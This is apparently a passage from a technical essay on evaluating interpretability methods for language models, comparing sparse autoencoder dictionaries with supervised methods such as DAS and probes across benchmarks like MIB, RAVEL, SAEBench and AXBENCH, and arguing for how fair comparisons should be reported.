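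DAS has the highest average in every row, and SAE features do worse than raw coordinates. Mueller and colleagues call these coordinates "neurons", but they are coordinates of the residual stream, and there is no special reason to think they are the right basis. The raw coordinates' good results don't show that the model stores each variable in its own coordinate, because the mask can select as many coordinates as necessary and none of them has to be meaningful by itself.

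Some rankings reverse from one task to another. PCA has a higher average than the SAE on science questions but a lower one on the position of an answer. Mueller and colleagues suspect that the second task has too few examples, about 100, to find good principal components. When methods are compared by their best layer instead of their average across layers, PCA scores higher than the SAE on the second task too, and the whole vector scores slightly higher than DAS on science questions.

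Mueller and colleagues treat DAS as a ceiling for unsupervised methods such as SAEs. This is reasonable, since DAS estimates how well a linear method can do when given labels. But comparing DAS with an SAE is a poor test of whether one basis is enough, because DAS has three advantages. It learns its directions from labels, it can learn new directions for every variable, and it has more adjustable parameters. In Llama's 4,096-dimensional stream, each direction that DAS learns has 4,096 entries, while a mask over SAE features has only one yes-or-no setting per feature.

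A better test would compare DAS with a supervised method that uses one basis for all the variables. This method could train a single linear map on the labels for every variable and give each variable its own coordinates. The gap in performance between this map and maps trained separately for each variable would measure how much is lost by sharing a basis. The map should allow skewed directions, since a rotation would keep all the variables at right angles.

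Methods can also score higher by using more flexible maps. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025) reports that, in a competition based on MIB, methods that used nonlinear functions in training located variables substantially better. This could be real progress, but Sutter and colleagues obtained perfect scores with nonlinear maps on untrained networks. Mueller and colleagues keep a private test set, but this does not catch every map that does the computation itself. In the benchmark's separate task of finding circuits, they account for size by testing each method's circuits at ten sizes, from 0.1 per cent of the connections to all of them. The score for locating variables does not similarly penalise a complicated map.

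### What the tasks assume about the variables

RAVEL's tasks favour features that represent attributes over features that represent individual items. Suppose a dictionary has one feature for Paris and one for Tokyo. Swapping them changes the continent, as intended, but also changes the country and the language, so the dictionary scores about half the available marks at best. It would get this score even if the circuits that recall facts about Paris read the Paris feature's exact direction. In Bushnaq's example, such a test would give the fifty attribute features a higher score than the thousand animal features.

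The requirement to leave other attributes alone can also penalise an accurate description. In the two-dimensional version of that example, the mouse is (0.71, −0.71) and the bear is (0.71, 0.71). If we replace the mouse's size with the bear's, the mouse's vector becomes the bear's vector, and the input to the bear circuit rises from 0 to 1. The size direction is correct, but changing the value along it also changes the animal. Huang and colleagues found that all five of their supervised methods had difficulty separating country from language, and latitude from longitude. They take this as information about the model, not only as a failure of the methods. It could mean that circuits read overlapping directions, or that the model computes the language from the country in a later step.

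The addition task in MIB assumes that the model carries the 1 as people do on paper. For example, the experimenter runs the model on 17 + 25, which has a carry, and replaces the carry with the one from 30 + 47, which has none. The model should then answer 32 instead of 42. No method succeeded often on this task, and in Gemma 2 2B all methods were at chance. Mueller and colleagues suggest that the model may have no carry variable, or may represent it nonlinearly. The first explanation fits the evidence that Llama represents numbers on a helix, where the circle with period 100 handles the carry. Tasks based on the angles of the helix might therefore give quite different scores, so the low scores on this task are weak evidence of which method best finds the variables a model does have.

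*SAEBench* (Karvonen, Rager et al., 2025) uses a test that favours the item code. The test picks the single dictionary feature that best separates examples of a concept from other text, then measures how well a probe on that feature alone detects the concept. A dictionary with a Monday feature would pass easily. A dictionary with the two coordinates of the weekday circle would fail for Monday, because the first coordinate is 0.62 on both Monday and Saturday, and the second is higher on Tuesday than on Monday. With both features, the probe could pick out any day on the circle. *SAEBench* also reports results for two and five features, but it focuses on one because people find a concept easiest to interpret when it has a single feature.

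Their other labelled tests cover categories such as professions, languages and first letters. None involves a relation like "three days later", where a shared rotation would help most.

### One dictionary, several rankings

Even when every method has to commit to one basis, the ranking can depend on the measure. Karvonen and colleagues trained over 200 SAEs of seven designs, with about 4,000 to 65,000 features, and compared them on eight measures:

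- how well the reconstruction preserves the model's predictions
- how accurately a language model can describe when a feature is active
- how well a few features detect a concept
- whether a feature has gaps, such as a "starts with S" feature that misses some words because narrower features cover them
- the score on RAVEL
- whether switching off features removes dangerous biological knowledge without harming other knowledge
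- whether removing a few features stops a classifier from using an irrelevant clue, such as gender when it should identify a profession
- whether removing the features for one category affects only that category

Matryoshka SAEs, which learn broad and narrow features together, did best on five of the eight measures at the usual levels of sparsity, although they were slightly worse at reconstruction. The original ReLU design was behind on five measures, but it was the best at detecting a concept with a single feature when it had 65,000 features and more than 200 were active at once. Larger dictionaries preserved predictions better and their features were easier to describe, but in most designs they had more gaps and were worse at removing an irrelevant clue.

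Karvonen and colleagues do not combine the eight measures into one score, because the weights would be arbitrary. Choosing them would be much like choosing the number of lookups in the weekday example. Comparing the SAEs with one another is fair, because they all use a fixed dictionary and use labels only to select features from it. Comparing them with the supervised ceiling for the RAVEL measure, a score of 0.87, is less fair, because the method behind that score learned its directions from labels. It also made ten passes through the training data, while the method that selected SAE features made two.

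*AXBENCH* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) compared SAEs with simpler methods on two tasks for each of 500 concepts. In the detection task, each method was used to classify texts by whether they contained the concept. In the steering task, it was used to change the activations of Gemma 2 so that the model would write about the concept. A language model then rated the result from 0 to 2 for relevance to the instruction, fluency and presence of the concept. Most of the supervised methods learned a new direction for each concept from 144 examples, while the SAEs used existing features.

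| Method | Detection (AUC) | Steering (0 to 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Difference between average activations | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| Linear probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |
| ReFT-r1, trained on both tasks | 0.938 | 0.543 |
| Prompting | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| SAE feature chosen with labels | 0.917 | 0.157 |
| SAE feature chosen by its description | 0.695 | 0.165 |

The large gap in detection comes mostly from the labels rather than the dictionary. When Wu and colleagues used the training examples to choose the SAE feature, the gap between the SAE and the best method shrank by about 90 per cent. The detection task is also easy. A classifier that only counted the words in a text, without using the model's activations, scored 0.914, so a high score is weak evidence about which directions the model uses.

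Linear probes were much better than SAE features at detection but worse at steering. One possible reason is that the best direction for reading a variable can differ from the best one for changing it, even for the same concept and layer. In the skewed basis made of (1, 0) and (1, 1), a probe reads the first coefficient with the weights (1, −1). But adding (1, −1) to the activation vector raises the first coefficient by 2 and lowers the second by 1. An SAE has separate directions for reading and writing, while the probe used one direction for both.

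### Descriptions that people can read

Methods can also be compared by how well people can understand their features, which can rank them differently from tests of what the model uses. Karvonen and colleagues found that SAE features were much easier for a language model to describe than MLP neurons, principal components or raw coordinates. But in MIB, SAE features were no better than raw coordinates for locating variables. These results are compatible because a feature can be active on texts that clearly have something in common without being a variable in the algorithm under test.

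A feature can be readable without reflecting anything the model learned. Karvonen and colleagues trained SAEs on a version of Pythia-1B with random weights. The features were only slightly harder to describe than those from the trained model, although they were much worse at detecting concepts. Some of what makes a feature readable probably comes from the input text rather than the network's computation.

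In *Choosing the right basis for interpretability*, Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues (2024) tested readability directly with 481 people. They used two image classifiers, ResNet50 and VGG16, so their results may not carry over to language models. In each trial, a participant saw nine images that strongly activated a neuron or a dictionary direction, and nine contrasting images. The participant then chose which of two new images matched the first group, so guessing would be right half the time.

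| Experiment | Neurons | Dictionary |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet50 | 78.8% | 83.5% |
| ResNet50, with similar subjects in both groups | 76.2% | 85.1% |
| VGG16, with similar subjects in both groups | 77.1% | 81.5% |

The second experiment corrects a flaw in the first. If all the contrasting images show monkeys, a participant can choose the image without a monkey without noticing the pattern that activates the neuron. When Colin and colleagues chose contrasting images with similar subjects, the dictionary's advantage almost doubled, from 4.7 to 8.9 percentage points.

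The choice of basis also affected which network seemed easier to understand. ResNet50 was significantly easier than VGG16 with dictionary directions, but there was no significant difference with neurons. Colin and colleagues attribute this to greater superposition in ResNet50, whose dictionary directions are spread over more neurons.

In this comparison, the neurons were one fixed basis, but the dictionary directions came from a new basis for each neuron. For each neuron, the researchers took the 300 images that activated it most, learned ten new directions from the layer's activations on those images, and kept the direction that was most often the strongest. They used no labels, but a single dictionary for the whole layer might not do as well, and they recommend testing one. They also found that the classifiers' decisions were about as sensitive to the dictionary directions as to the neurons.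 This shows that the directions matter to the output, but not that later layers read the activations along those directions.

### What a fair comparison should report

Researchers should report results separately for each task, layer and token position. An average over layers penalises a method for missing a variable that exists only in some layers, while reporting only the best layer hides how rarely the method works. Separate results matter even more for tasks like line-breaking, where a single score would hide that the basis giving the simpler description changes between steps.

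Results can also differ between models. When Mueller and colleagues looked for circuits in the name-completion task, the method that tests every connection by patching had the lowest error in GPT-2, 0.02. In Qwen-2.5, its error was 0.49, while another method reached 0.01. They think the method may have done worse in Qwen-2.5 partly because they ran it on fewer examples, since it is slow.

A report should also state who chose the basis, when, and with what labels. In AXBENCH, using labels to choose the feature raised an SAE's score from 0.695 to 0.917. Where possible, it would help to report results for a basis fixed before anyone saw the task, a fixed basis with features selected using labels, and a basis learned from the labels. The difference between the first two results would show the value of choosing features with labels, and the difference between the last two would show the value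 of choosing new directions.

Conversions between bases also add complexity, and how to count them depends on whether the network or the researcher performs them. Llama turns months into numbers with its own weights, so a complete description of the mechanism has to include that conversion. If a researcher fits a new rotation for each task and nothing in the network corresponds to the change, the rotation adds to the complexity of the explanation. One could measure this addition by counting the rotation's adjustable parameters. The weekday example shows why one should give the counting rule alongside the total.

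A benchmark should include tasks of both kinds on the same activations. For weekdays, it could test facts about single days, such as which day a newspaper comes out, and relations between days, such as which day comes four days later. A method that does well on only one kind may still be useful, but its score doesn't show that its basis can describe the whole layer. Nobody knows how many circuits of each kind a language model has, so any fixed mix of tasks is a guess. It would be safer to report how the ranking of methods changes with the mix.

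### The case for a fixed basis

A researcher who doesn't yet know what a model is doing has no labels for DAS or probes, but a dictionary can still provide a list of candidate features, as it did for Gurnee and colleagues in the line-breaking study. This is a good argument against judging methods mainly by how well they fit known tasks. Even the concepts in AXBENCH came from descriptions of SAE features. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that their supervised methods only work for concepts known in advance, and they regard these methods and SAEs as complementary.

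A fixed basis also lets researchers recognise the same part of a model in different tasks. Anthropic's researchers used one to tell that Haiku uses the same lookup feature for sums and for citation years. With a separate basis for each task, they would have had to compare two unrelated descriptions to notice this. Fixing the basis in advance also makes overfitting harder, because researchers can't adjust the directions to support a particular hypothesis.

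To help researchers discover an unknown variable, a dictionary only has to reveal something that leads them to it. Its features don't have to match the directions that circuits read. Existing labelled benchmarks can't measure this well, because someone has to know a concept to label it. Karvonen and colleagues say that their labelled tests cover only a small part of each dictionary. A more direct test would be to train a hidden behaviour into a model and measure how often researchers find it with each method.

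But a fixed dictionary can miss some behaviours. SAEs trained with different random seeds can produce widely different dictionaries, so a behaviour that is easy to see in one may be hard to find in another. Using several dictionaries would reduce this risk but make tasks harder to compare. A practical compromise is to search with a fixed dictionary, then learn the directions separately for each circuit and test them on new inputs. It is then reasonable to choose the dictionary for its coverage and readability, and to reserve the stricter tests for claims about how a particular circuit works.
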